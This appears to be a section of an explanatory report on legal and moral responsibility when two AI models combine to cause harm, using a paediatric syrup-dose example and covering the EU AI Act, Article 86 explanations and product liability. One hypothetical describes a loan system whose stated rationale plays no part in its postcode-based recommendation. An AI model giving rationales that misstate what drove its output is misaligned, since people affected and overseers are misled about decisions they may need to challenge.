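### Whether responsibility falls on whoever acts last

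A tempting way to simplify all this is to hold the last actor responsible:

1. The answerer could have rejected the rationale.
2. No other model acted between its answer and the harm.
3. Whoever has the last chance to prevent a harm is responsible for it.
4. Therefore, the answerer's side is responsible and the author's side isn't.

The argument has some appeal because it gives a clear answer and encourages companies to check text from other models before acting on it. Common law once had a similar rule, known as last clear chance, for accidents in which both sides had been careless. Most American states have since replaced it with rules that divide the loss.

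One weakness is that the nurse acts last in the syrup case. If the third premise is true, responsibility falls on the nurse rather than the answerer, though the nurse may know less about the system than anyone else involved. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

The author may also have known something that the answerer couldn't check. If the syrup's concentration appears only in the rationale and the author got it wrong, even a perfectly careful answerer would report the wrong dose. The first premise is then false, and the author had the last real chance to prevent the error. Canale and Soulis provide some evidence that the end of a run is often too late to fix a mistake. When they let a strong model correct a failed run only at its last step, it scored 17.1 points lower than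 when it could choose which step to correct.

A more general objection is that the builder chose both models and decided what each would receive. These decisions can determine whether the answerer has a realistic chance of catching a mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave models the same wrong claims, presented either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were attributed to another source. A builder who puts the author's rationale where the answerer's own reasoning would go may therefore weaken the system's only check on mistakes.

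The builder could also reverse the order, so that the answerer proposes a dose and the author reviews it. By the argument above, this would transfer responsibility from one model's developer to the other's, even though the same company would still have made all the decisions. The order in which the models run helps show what each could have prevented, but it doesn't determine who is responsible.

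### The problem of many hands

The developers of both models, the company that combined them, the hospital that bought the system and the nurse could all have contributed to the syrup dose. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, in a study of public officials. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they had contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, rather than blaming only the person at the top or everyone in the organisation equally.

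Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some fatal. Programmers, managers, engineers and hospital staff all played some part. Nissenbaum warned that people also use the computer as a scapegoat, and they can now do the same with a model by saying "the model got it wrong".

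Chockler and Halpern's formula shows how adding models can make this worse. If eleven models vote on the dose and all choose 7 mL, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, as in the 11–0 election. An engineer would normally welcome low degrees because no single fault can then bring the system down, but they also leave the parents with nobody whose contribution looks decisive. The separate companies may also hold different parts of the record.

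Nissenbaum supported strict liability for software, which makes the producer pay for harm whether or not it was careless. For the syrup system, the simplest arrangement would make one organisation, such as the company that combined the models, answerable to patients from the start. It could then use its contracts to recover money from whichever supplier was at fault. The parents would get an answer without having to establish which model dropped the carry. The error would still be worth investigating, to prevent it from happening again.

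### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance according to each organisation's role. The provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it professionally. In the syrup example, the provider would be the company that combined the two models, and the deployer would be the hospital. The developers of the two models have separate duties if their models are general-purpose.

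Under Article 25, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider will need. A deployer can also become the provider by substantially modifying the system, so the hospital might take on all the provider's duties if it replaced the answerer with a cheaper model.

Most of this doesn't apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit checks. For high-risk products under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, the date is August 2028. A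 dose calculator would probably belong to this later group.

| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell companies that build on a general-purpose model what it can and can't do | The model's developer | Since August 2025 for new models |
| Agree in writing on information and access for high-risk systems | Suppliers and the provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, and keep its logs for at least six months | The deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
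| Explain a decision to the person affected | The deployer, for most Annex III uses | Probably of little practical use before December 2027 |

The last date is uncertain because Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties. But the right covers only systems classified as high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027. If the dose calculator is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the child's parents don't seem to have this right.

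### Whether an unused rationale can count as an explanation

When a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 86 entitles them to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Suppose a bank uses two models to assess loans. The author writes that the applicant's income is too low, and the answerer recommends refusal. The bank then sends the applicant the author's rationale, even though repeated runs have shown that the answerer gives the same recommendation whatever the rationale contains, and that its answer depends on the applicant's postcode.

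The bank could argue that an explanation only has to give accurate facts that justify the decision. Judges and officials often give reasons that support a ruling without describing everything that led them to it, and low income may be a good reason to refuse a loan.

That reading defeats much of the purpose of the right, which is to help people understand and challenge decisions. The applicant might spend a year earning more, be refused again, and never learn that the postcode mattered or that they might have a discrimination claim. The Act's wording also refers to the decision taken, and a reason that made no difference isn't obviously an element of that decision.

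A court ruling on an older right supports this stricter view. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that data protection law entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". This right is already in force, though it covers only decisions made by automated means. The court wasn't considering rationales written by a second model, but a rationale that played no part in the decision would probably fail that standard.

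The result could differ if a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer reads the rationale, finds the income too low and refuses the loan for that reason, the rationale explains the bank's decision, even though the answerer ignored it. The bank would still have to describe the system's role honestly, including its recommendation based on the postcode. If the bank hasn't tested whether the answerer uses the rationales, it should say only that the system received the rationale, not that the system recommended refusal because of it.

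### Who pays

A duty to explain doesn't compensate people who are harmed. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system.

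The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and an injured person can claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible. If technical complexity makes the link between defect and injury excessively hard to prove, a court can presume the link once the claimant shows it is likely. Under these rules, the child's family could mostly leave the companies to settle how responsibility is divided between author and answerer.

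The United States has no equivalent federal law, so injured people rely mainly on state negligence and product liability law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and allow claims against developers for defective design or failure to warn. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Neither had become law by early December 2026, and any bill Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse.

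The child would be a third party in this sense, because the hospital bought the system and the family had no contract with any developer. Easier access to the courts would help the family bring a claim. Each of the two developers would have a strong incentive to argue that the other's model was the cause, and the developers would hold the encrypted reasoning that might settle the dispute.
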